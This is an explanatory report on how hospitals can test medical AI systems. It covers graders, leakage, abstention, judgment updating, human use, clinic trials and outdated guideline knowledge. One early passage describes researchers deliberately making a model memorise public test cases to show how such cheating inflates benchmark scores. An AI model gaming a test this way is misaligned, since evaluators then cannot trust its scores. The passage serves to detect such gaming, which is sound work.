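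A grader can also agree with clinicians on most notes and still be useless if errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes in which a grader misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the grader has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is 0.8 in the first case and slightly below zero in the second. Severe errors should be rare in a hospital's test, so the supplier needs to report how many of the severe errors identified by clinicians the grader also found.

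Clinicians should mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample must include answers the grader passed, because nobody would otherwise check those again. The hospital should choose the grader's model and instructions before testing and keep them unchanged. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

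Leakage can invalidate a test. If the questions and answers have been on the internet, a model may have learned them in training, and its score then reflects memory of the test. MedQA and HealthBench are both public. A low score on new questions does not prove that an older score was inflated, because the new questions may be harder. The clearest check is to compare scores on public and withheld cases from the same source.

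Wu and colleagues set up such a check by publishing 30% of NOHARM's cases in June 2026 and keeping 70% private. To see how cheating would affect the scores, they gave one model the public cases and expert answers along with each question, and trained a small version of MedGemma on the public cases until it had memorised them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed this pattern. The check would miss a model that had also learned the private cases, but that is unlikely because their details were altered and access to them is restricted.

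### Declining to answer

Most examination scores reward guessing. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A hospital would usually prefer "I don't know" to a guess, so it has to measure abstention separately.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on general-knowledge questions. It calculates the share of a model's incorrect or declined answers that were incorrect. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

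A low share of guesses does not by itself make a model better. Suppose one system knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows only 70 and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives about six wrong answers and declines four questions. The second gives about one wrong answer and declines 29. The second system is safer for someone who would act on any answer, but far less useful to a doctor who checks the answers. The 59% and 4% figures also come from general questions, so neither predicts how a model would handle a gap in its medical knowledge.

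A medical version should mix questions that the system should answer with questions that it should not, for example because no guideline covers the case. The tester then counts needless refusals as well as wrong answers, as the MHRA workshop did with SmartGuideline. Both counts matter because making a system more cautious can also reduce its correct answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new instruction cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to the study's automated judge, but also cut correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. A judge from a different model family put the reduction in overconfidence at only 13.1 points.

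Some systems give a probability in place of a refusal. Such a system is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. One common check is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

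### When the patient's condition changes

Written tests usually present a case once, but a patient's condition changes while the doctor is still deciding, and a system in continuous use may be shown its own earlier opinion. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how well models revise such an opinion. They used US intensive-care records of 1,000 patients who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not. They gave a model each patient's measurements at up to four points in the first 24 hours and asked for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day. They did this both with the measurements alone and with the model's previous assessment added.

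Adding the previous assessment made the estimate worse more often than better. Across 4,580 estimates after the first, the error grew in 46.2% of cases, shrank in 30.3% and stayed the same in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Zeng and Zhang found nearly the same pattern with a second group of patients and a different outcome, the need for drugs to support blood pressure. In the ventilator group, average error rose in all eight models they tried, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

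Zeng and Zhang separated the causes with two further experiments. In one, they kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the breathing measurements. The main model's estimate moved in the right direction, but it rose by 45 points on strong evidence of worsening and fell by 26 on equally strong evidence of improvement. Part of that difference arises because an estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the model still reacted more to worsening than to improvement when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle.

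In the other experiment, the patient's measurements stayed fixed and the previous estimate was invented. Raising it from 10% to 90% moved the model's new estimate by 26 points. Giving an earlier opinion some weight is reasonable if it was based on information that is no longer available, but these estimates had no such basis. Telling the model to consider the new evidence first, or warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong, reduced the earlier estimate's influence but did not improve accuracy, and the warning slightly lowered it.

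The models were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and poor at the task to begin with. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, the main model, Qwen3-8B, rated the first as higher risk only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than that of answering "50%" every time. Zeng and Zhang tested none of the leading commercial models, so the size of the effect in a product a hospital might buy is unknown.

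A tester can easily check whether the system revises its first answer when it receives new facts. The tester gives it a case in stages, with the decisive fact last, then gives the complete case in a fresh conversation and compares the answers. In a test of advice about aspirin, the first message could describe a healthy woman of 57, and a later one could mention that she had a stomach bleed last year. If the system still treats aspirin as an option in the staged conversation but not in the fresh one, it has failed to revise its first answer.

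### What people do with the answers

The tests described so far examine the system alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,298 members of the public in the UK one of ten medical scenarios. They asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

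Working alone from the scenario text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who had no assigned chatbot. In the transcripts, users left out important symptoms and then overlooked correct suggestions in the replies. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

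These models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario and may have cared less than someone who was ill. Even so, testing the models alone would have missed most of the problem, so any service for the public needs to be tested with people like those who will use it.

Doctors lose information too. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources such as internet searches, for two they had a GPT-5.4 chat window, and for two they could use anything. The same grader marked the physicians' plans and the systems' answers.

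Physicians with AI help wrote better plans than physicians with conventional resources, but they scored below many of the AI systems alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Combining their plans with everything the assistant suggested would have produced higher scores than either alone. Each therefore made up for some of the other's errors, though a grader that rewards completeness would also favour the combined plans. The study had no real patients and didn't measure whether the longer plans would have led to better care.

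According to Gong and colleagues, earlier trials found that giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did better than they did.

### Trials in clinics

A study in working clinics can detect effects that written cases can't, such as doctors ignoring warnings because there are too many. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI and Penda, which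 both gain from a good result, ran the study together.

Few other clinics have produced comparable evidence. Gong and colleagues cite a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical use. Results on past cases are stronger. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from the clinical reference service epocrates, summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 did better than physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. epocrates still advises using such models only to supplement a doctor's judgement until someone has tested them on new patients.

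Even a large clinic trial can miss rare but severe errors, so a hospital still needs the written tests on high-risk questions.

### Medical models, search tools and general models

Models with medical training mostly do no better on these tests than general ones. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested models on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical models scored below comparable general ones. Its explanation is that developers had built the medical models on older foundation models and trained them mainly on research papers instead of patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models, apart from the largest MedGemma tested, did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, this doesn't show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

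On *LiveMedBench*, the 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma scored 5.9% and Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.4%, both far below GPT-5.2's 39.2%. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, against 80.2% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma did well on factual questions but scored 81.7% on writing management plans, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. Medical training seems to let a small model come close to some much larger ones, but it has not produced a model that beats the best general ones. A small model still helps a hospital that wants to run the system on its own computers.

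Search tools for clinicians could have an advantage because of the documents they find. Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant of a widely used medical reference, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Spichak reports that the general models did better on all three measures. Three AI models marked the answers to 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that the design had "fundamental flaws". Reviewers criticised the first draft for lacking physician ratings and raised the possibility that the general models had seen the answers in training. The team then added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries, and three physicians rated each answer without knowing its source.

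OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to support a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, considered the physicians' ratings the most persuasive part of the study but thought they would favour general models, which write more fluently.

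A later preprint reached the opposite result. 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro again and newer versions of GPT and Claude, without knowing which model wrote which, and they preferred OpenEvidence. Doctors had sent 620 of the 807 questions to OpenEvidence, so those questions were realistic but came from people who had already chosen the product and knew what to ask it. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians, although none of the study's authors worked for the company.

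NOHARM is the closest thing to a neutral comparison, and the clinical search tools did better in it than the general models. Its grader was a general model, so any bias towards its own kind would have worked against this result. Wu and colleagues report some outside interests, including paid consulting for Google DeepMind and Meta, but no funding from the makers of the clinical tools. They could run automated tests only on tools whose makers granted access. They also note that the general models did best when instructed to be thorough, while many clinical tools did better without such instructions.

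Companies now use the results in their marketing. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names the company's LiSA tool as the system with severe errors in 2.9% of cases. Phull (2026), chief medical officer of Doximity, a network for US physicians, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull does not mention that, according to AMBOSS, LiSA beat Doximity's tool.

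NOHARM gives a hospital reason to include a clinical search tool among its candidates, but it doesn't show which product to buy. Both the general models and the products have changed since July. To decide, the hospital can run a comparison itself, using a few hundred questions from its own doctors, the exact versions on offer, and clinicians who rate the answers without knowing which product produced them.

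## Testing whether the model's knowledge is current

A hospital could run all the tests described so far and still miss outdated advice. Most medical facts stay the same from one year to the next, so the few test questions about changed recommendations have little effect on the total score. To find outdated knowledge, a tester has to collect the changed recommendations and score the model's answers about them separately.

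### How an average hides outdated advice

Suppose a test has 950 questions about stable facts, such as which organ makes insulin, and 50 about recommendations that have changed in the past few years. A model that answers 96% of the stable questions correctly (912) and 40% of the changed ones (20) scores 932 out of 1,000, or 93.2%. A hospital that sees only this overall score has no reason to suspect that the model is wrong about most of the changed recommendations.

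Those 50 questions have little effect on the total score. The model would score 91.2% if it got all of them wrong and 96.2% if it got all of them right. The total can also stay the same when the model gets worse on changed advice. A new version that answers ten more stable questions correctly and ten fewer changed ones would still score 93.2%, although its accuracy on changed advice would have halved.

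Reporting the 50 questions separately solves this problem, but 50 is a small sample. If the model answers 20 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. With the same 40% score on 400 changed questions, the range would be about 35% to 45%. Few general test sets include that many, so the tester has to look for them elsewhere.

### Writing the questions

The tester first compares successive versions of one organisation's guideline on one topic to find recommendations that differ. For example, the 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure adopted a new risk calculator and lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which people with mildly raised blood pressure should start drug treatment, from 10% to 7.5%. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) turned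 this change into the case of a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%. The old advice was to change his habits and hold off on drugs, but the new advice is to start drugs as well.

The man's risk has to fall between the two thresholds, because a man at 5% or 12% would get the same advice under both versions, and his case wouldn't show which version the model had learned. The team also chose a patient whose risk on the old calculator was 8.1%, which keeps him between the thresholds whichever calculator the model uses.

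Next the tester writes the answer options. Guan and colleagues built a test called TempoMed-Bench from their guideline histories. Each question has five options: the new advice, the old advice, two plausible treatments that match neither version, and "I don't know". For a healthy 64-year-old asking about aspirin, the new advice would be "do not start" and the old advice would be "decide individually".

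Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. Guan and colleagues began with 23,195 papers from a free archive of medical articles and reduced them to the 3,411 guideline histories. A language model then compared the current guideline with each earlier version, and a second model graded every difference the first one found. The second model had to reject any pair that concerned different patients or different decisions. In an example from its instructions, the old recommendation is about complicated diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and the new one is about draining a pelvic abscess. The abscess is a complication of the disease, but the new advice does not replace the old recommendation because it covers a narrower group that the old guideline never singled out. After applying these rules and requiring the full text of every version, Guan and colleagues had 721 differences and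 turned each into one question.

Clinicians should check each difference before anyone uses it. Guan and colleagues report no such check, and MedRevQA, a set of Cochrane questions compiled by Vladika and colleagues, shows why it matters. They used GPT-4o-mini to write its questions and verdicts, which cover 16,501 reviews. When a physician and a biomedical engineer examined 100 of the questions, 92 verdicts were correct. A change involves two verdicts, so if errors were independent, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.92²), and some apparent changes in medical opinion would be labelling errors. The two reviewers therefore checked and corrected all 512 questions with a changed verdict, which form a separate set, MedChangeQA. Vladika and colleagues report no similar check of the 1,023 questions whose verdict seemed to stay the same, so MedChangeQA may lack some real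 changes.

The clinician doing this work needs both guideline texts open, because a doctor's memory can be out of date too.

The tester separately counts answers that match the new advice, answers that match the old advice, other wrong answers, and refusals. An invented treatment means the model lacks knowledge of the subject or has misinterpreted the case, whereas a superseded treatment may come from thorough but outdated knowledge and will look reasonable to a doctor who learned the same thing.

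### How often models choose the old advice

Guan and colleagues gave the 721 questions to 14 models, with the options in three orders to cancel out any preference for an option's position. The table shows seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of old advice among the answers that matched either version. Rows do not add to 100% because some replies named no valid option, including about 9% of replies from the three OpenAI models.

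| Model | New advice | Old advice | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Old, as share of old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 22% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 28% |
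| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 32% |

GPT-5 chose the old advice about ten times as often as either of the two unrelated treatments. A guessing model would have picked all three about equally often, so most of GPT-5's mistakes seem to come from using outdated advice. Some of the difference may come from how the questions were made, since the old option was real advice and the other two were invented, so a well-trained model could rule them out more easily.

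Accuracy is a misleading measure of how up to date the models are. GPT-4o has the lowest accuracy in the table because it declined more than a third of the questions. When it did choose between the old and new advice, it chose the old less often than any other model listed. Google trained MedGemma-4B further on medical material, but it chose old advice about as often as the general Gemma-3-4B.

A hospital with a 1% limit on seriously harmful answers could not accept a 15% rate of outdated advice without knowing which of those answers could injure someone. The rate might be higher in actual use, because each question in TempoMed-Bench names the guideline and the year it appeared, which indicates the version the model should give, and doctors rarely include those details.

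MedChangeQA provides weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than Vladika and colleagues claim. They asked eight models to choose one of three verdicts for each question. When the verdict had changed, the models gave the old one between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. The researchers conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but a model choosing at random would give the old verdict 33% of the time.

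The measure also fails to separate caution from outdated knowledge. Many of the older reviews had found too little evidence to decide. A model that always answered "insufficient evidence" would match the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions (46%) and the newest on only 160 (31%). A model that always answered "supported" would match the old verdict 30% of the time and the newest 43%, so it would look current even with no medical knowledge.

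Vladika and colleagues also compared F1 scores, which combine precision (how often a model is right when it gives a particular verdict) and recall (how many of the cases with that verdict it finds). They averaged the score across the three verdicts, so a model gains less by favouring one of them. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the newest, but only by 0.2 to 4.8 points. The other two scored higher against the newest verdicts, Llama 3.3 by 7.4 points and OLMo 2 by 2.9.

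All eight models did poorly on the full MedRevQA set, with F1 scores between 36.5 and 45.7 out of 100, possibly because summarising a whole review in one of three words is hard. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane reviews and several kinds of guideline. Both models were most accurate on structured guideline recommendations. Guidelines are therefore probably a better source than reviews for testing whether a model's knowledge is current, as well as being closer to what doctors ask about.

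### Accepting the old advice alongside the new

Doctors often have a treatment in mind and ask whether it is right. A model that would choose the new advice from a list may still agree when a doctor proposes the old advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. For each, they wrote a contradictory "outdated" version by changing an age limit, a test threshold, the way care is delivered, the strength of the advice or the treatment itself.

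A language model then placed every recommendation in 11 short clinical scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the others added a detail that might sway the judgement, such as the patient's self-diagnosis or income. With two versions of each recommendation, this made 4,290 scenarios (195 × 11 × 2). The team called the test DriftMedQA and gave it to seven models, which had to accept or reject the advice in each scenario.

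GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones, so it accepted both contradictory versions in at least half of the pairs. The average of its two scores, 65%, was the best of the seven models, but a model that agreed with everything would score 50%. Ministral-8B, a small model, rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations, but its average was no better than about 60%. It can therefore have accepted only around 40% of the current ones, and it appears to have tended to reject recommendations in general.

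A test of whether a model's knowledge is current should therefore ask the model to accept or reject proposed advice, as well as to choose between options. It should present the old and new versions in separate conversations and count how often the model accepts both. Counting only rejections of old advice would favour Ministral-8B, and counting only acceptances of new advice would favour Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 92% of the new advice but rejected 27.8% of the old.

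Wu, Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to search a collection containing the 195 current recommendations and add the two closest matches to each question. The second was preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair, here the one that endorses the current advice. Training continued until the model distinguished every current recommendation from its outdated version. Each remedy improved the average score, and the two together worked best.

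Retrieval alone made two small models worse at rejecting old advice. Among pairs where Llama-3-8B accepted at least one version, it accepted both 45% of the time with neither remedy, 70% with retrieval alone, 43% with preference fine-tuning alone, and 26% with both. Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved passage may lead a model to endorse a similar but wrong recommendation if the passage doesn't make the difference obvious.

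These figures probably overstate how well both remedies work. The collection contained only the right answers, and the search found the correct one 92% of the time. A real collection would also include thousands of documents on other subjects. The team tested the fine-tuned models on new scenarios, but the recommendations were the same ones the models had memorised. The team could fine-tune only three small models and did not report testing whether the training had damaged other knowledge.

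A more basic problem is that the test's outdated advice was invented. No guideline had ever recommended most of it, so a model could hardly have learned it from old documents. When GPT-4o accepts this advice, the test shows that it tends to agree with plausible but wrong advice. That is dangerous, but it has a different cause from outdated knowledge and might persist in a newly trained model. When Wu, Xu and colleagues published the work at a conference in November 2025, they renamed the test ConflictMedQA and changed the abstract to describe the recommendations that models struggle to reject as "incorrect" instead of "outdated", which is more accurate.

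### Whether the knowledge cutoff explains the errors

If the knowledge cutoff were the only cause of outdated answers, a buyer could check the cutoff date and assume the model knew everything before it. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* supports the view that the cutoff is the cause. It tests models on 363 multiple-choice questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data end before June 2023, scored significantly lower than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored above 90%. A later version, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), reports the same results and attributes them more to recent training data than to model size.

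The design cannot separate the effect of a later training cutoff from that of greater general ability, because the models with later cutoffs are also newer and more capable. LLaMA-3.3-70B, for example, has about five times as many weights as LLaMA-2-13B. All 363 questions concern changed advice. If the researchers had also asked about advice that stayed the same, a similar lead for the newer models on those questions would have suggested that general ability explained it, while a lead only on changed advice would have suggested the cutoff did.

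In TempoMed-Bench, by contrast, accuracy fell gradually, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The two results may be compatible, because comparing models on either side of a single date can show only a jump, even if the underlying decline is gradual. An exceptional amount was also written about COVID-19 treatment, so the training data of a model trained after June 2023 probably included the new advice many times. A revised guideline on a rarer disease might appear in only a handful of documents even years later. A model's cutoff date may therefore be a fair guide to whether it knows about a widely discussed change but less reliable for obscure ones, although neither study tested this directly.

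Guan and colleagues and Vladika and colleagues both suggest that older advice influences models more because training text repeats it more often. Several findings are consistent with this explanation. All eight models in the MedRevQA study had cutoffs in 2023, and most of the newest verdicts in MedChangeQA appeared before then, so the models could have learned them. Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Many of the Cochrane reviews that models cited were about ten years old.

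There is little direct evidence that models give outdated verdicts because their training text repeats older reviews more often. Of the eight models, only OLMo 2 has training text that outsiders can search. That text mentions older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones, yet OLMo 2 gave the fewest outdated verdicts and did better against the newest verdicts than the old ones. If repetition were the main cause, OLMo 2 should have favored the old verdicts.

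The theory also combines two mechanisms, competition from old advice and a scarcity of text about anything recent. Results on MedRevQA hint that scarcity matters more. Scores fell with the year of the review across the whole set, and scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it. Most of the questions come from reviews that Cochrane never updated, so no older verdict existed to compete with the right one. Scarcity could therefore explain the fall, but competition could not. Recent questions may also be harder, for instance because they concern more specialised treatments.

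The remedy depends on why the model gives outdated advice. If the new advice is merely scarce in the training text, adding text about it should help. If the old advice is competing with it, the developer may also have to train the model away from the old version, which preference fine-tuning attempts. Researchers could test for competition in an open model by counting how often its training text states each version of a changed recommendation, then checking whether the ratio predicts which version the model gives. They would need to compare changes made in the same year to rule out the effect of recent questions being harder.

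### Advice for a given year

Some users need to know what a guideline said at an earlier date, such as a doctor reviewing a patient's 2018 treatment or a lawyer in a negligence case. Guan and colleagues tested models on this by changing only the year in each question, so that the superseded option became correct. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on these questions as on the originals.

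Models might do badly here because they have lost the old advice, or because they ignore the year and give the latest advice they have learned. To tell these apart, Guan and colleagues gave five models the old and new recommendations as separate statements and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each statement agreed with the guideline then in force. A model that had retained the history would accept the old statement until the year of the change and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the changes, which is probably two changes, since the published percentages fit a sample of 55. In 12.7% of cases it accepted the new statement and rejected the old one in every year, and in 78.2% its answers switched back and forth with no clear pattern.

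The standard is demanding because each change involves 54 yes-or-no answers (27 years × 2 statements). If a model had to get all of them right, one that was correct 95% of the time would succeed for only about 6% of changes. GPT-5's answers could therefore be fairly good year by year and still look erratic. Even so, the irregular answers suggest that models often don't attach dates to the recommendations they have learned. This weakens an otherwise simple remedy for hospitals, a standing instruction to "give the latest recommendation", which helps only if the model can tell which of two recommendations came later.

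Guan and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with search tools from two existing research systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up medical papers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question asks for | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Current advice | 78.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Earlier advice | 27.4 | 30.9 | 29.6 |
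| GPT-5 | Current advice | 79.7 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | Earlier advice | 37.7 | 51.9 | 43.6 |

The changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14, but the largest gain was on questions about earlier advice. On current advice, the best result was a gain of 5.6 points, by GPT-5 with ToolUniverse. It was the only clear improvement on those questions, because with 721 questions, differences of up to about four points could be chance. GPT-5 without search also scored higher here than its 70.7% in the main test, and Guan and colleagues don't explain why, so the search results should be compared only with the first column of this table.

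Both tools search the research literature broadly. A hospital's own system would more likely search a small collection of approved guidelines, and these figures don't show how well such a system would perform.

### Written plans instead of options

Multiple-choice options may prompt a model to give advice it would not otherwise have offered. Bergamaschi and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, tested models without them. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. The publisher had revised 283 US topics between the two editions, and 140 of them contained substantive clinical changes. The team used these 140 topics to generate 630 cases like that of the man with raised blood pressure, and asked seven of Google's Gemini models to write a plan for each. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans, including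 its own. A plan counted as correct only if it matched the updated recommendation or an equally appropriate alternative.

With no outside help, the models' plans were correct on average in 70.9% of the cases where advice had changed. On a larger set of 3,200 cases drawn from the whole reference work, the weakest model scored 71.6% and the strongest 83.1%. The average on changed advice was thus below even the weakest model's general score, though the comparison is loose because the two sets cover different cases and the grader used a more specific checklist for the changed ones. The invented example of 1,000 questions showed a similar pattern with a larger gap.

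To measure how much of the shortfall came from missing knowledge, the team also supplied the updated text with the question, which raised the average score by 15.0 points, to about 86%. Web search added only 4.6 points. Supplying the correct text eliminated roughly half of the models' errors on changed advice. The rest must have had other causes, such as misapplying the text to the patient or failing the grader's checklist. A hospital can run the same test by asking its own questions with and without the current guideline text.

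A written plan can get the main change right but omit one of its conditions. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, found that models recognise a revision more often than they fully incorporate it.

### When guidelines disagree between countries

Two recommendations can differ without either being out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an estimated 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. US guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for nearly everyone her age with diabetes. British guidance recommends routinely offering one only when that risk is 10% or more. A test with a US answer key would mark the correct British answer as wrong. If an older US guideline had used a similar threshold, the tester might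 also count the British answer as outdated.

The team wrote 731 such cases, each in a US and an international version, and told the models which region applied. Without the regional text, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Supplying the correct text cut the gap to 5.4 points. The cases themselves may explain some of the remaining gap, since the international versions draw on guidelines from several countries.

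The errors can be hard for a clinician to spot. Models sometimes used British terms, such as "999" for the ambulance number or "Hartmann's solution" for an intravenous fluid, while applying US thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. A British doctor could easily assume from the vocabulary that the model was following British guidance.

A hospital outside the United States should therefore base its test of whether a model's knowledge is current on the guidelines its own doctors follow, and record the country and issuing body for each question. TempoMed-Bench avoids part of the problem by comparing only guideline versions from the same organisation and naming that organisation in the question. It gives little information about which country's advice a model gives when the question names no guideline. The tester can check this by asking the same question with and without naming the country and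 comparing the answers.

### Keeping the test itself up to date

All of these studies relied heavily on language models, and often the model that wrote the questions came from the same family as one of the models answering them. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the DriftMedQA scenarios and was also one of the seven models tested. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini models to extract the changes, write the cases, answer them and mark the answers, and they acknowledge that this could favour their own models. They compared the grader with physicians on 200 general cases and found that it gave the same rating 89% of the time, but they did not check it on the cases about changed advice. Specialist clinicians had not reviewed the cases individually.

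A model can also miss a change that it hasn't learned about, or mistake a reworded sentence for a new recommendation. Having two different models extract changes independently would catch some of these mistakes, and clinicians can then focus on the disagreements. They should still check a sample of the changes that both models agreed on, because the models may lack the same knowledge.

These scores soon go out of date. The most capable model in TempoMed-Bench and in the COVID-19 study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the newest models in the MedRevQA and DriftMedQA studies are GPT-4o and others of similar age. Later models were trained on more recent text and may well reflect the changes that these models missed. The results are still evidence that the problem exists and varies widely between models, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a current product gives outdated advice.

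Test questions also go out of date. A question about a change made in 2022 becomes easier every year as more text repeats the new advice, so a model can score higher on an old test while falling behind on recent changes. Worse, if the guideline changes again, a model that gives the 2026 advice would lose points under an answer key based on the 2023 version, and a tester who trusted the key could reject the more current of two systems.

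Every question needs the date of the guideline behind it and a named person who checks whether that guideline is still in force. When a new version appears, the tester moves the old correct answer to the "old advice" option and writes a new correct answer. This produces a fresh question within days of the change. A hospital that requires its supplier to update the model within 14 days would need such a question to check that the supplier had met the deadline. Questions whose advice hasn't changed for several years can move to the stable set, where they help show whether an update has damaged the model's existing knowledge.

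## Giving the model current evidence with each question

Retrieval is usually the first remedy for outdated advice found in testing. The hospital can replace a guideline in the system's document library on the day a new version appears, which makes a 14-day deadline realistic. A doctor can also open and check the cited document, which isn't possible when the advice comes from the model's weights.

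### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer indexes the library. Software splits the documents into passages, often no longer than a paragraph or two. A keyword index records the words in each passage. A meaning-based index turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, so it can match a question about a "heart attack" with a guideline that mentions only "myocardial infarction", which a keyword index would miss.

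When a doctor asks whether a healthy 64-year-old should start aspirin, the system scores the passages against the question and ranks them. Many systems search both by keywords and by meaning, then merge the two rankings. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested one merging formula on medical questions. The formula gives a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for coming *r*-th in a ranking and adds up the points from both rankings. A passage that comes second in both scores 2/62, or 0.0323, while one that comes first by keywords and fifth by meaning scores slightly less, at 1/61 + 1/65, or 0.0318.

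The system then gives the model the top passages, the question and an instruction to cite the passages, and the model writes the answer. The system ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question and doesn't consider whether the advice is still in force unless the developer adds that information.

### Measured gains and losses

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four libraries that ranged from research abstracts to Yahoo Answers. Retrieval usually improved scores by no more than one or two points. It often lowered the smaller models' scores on multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the library.

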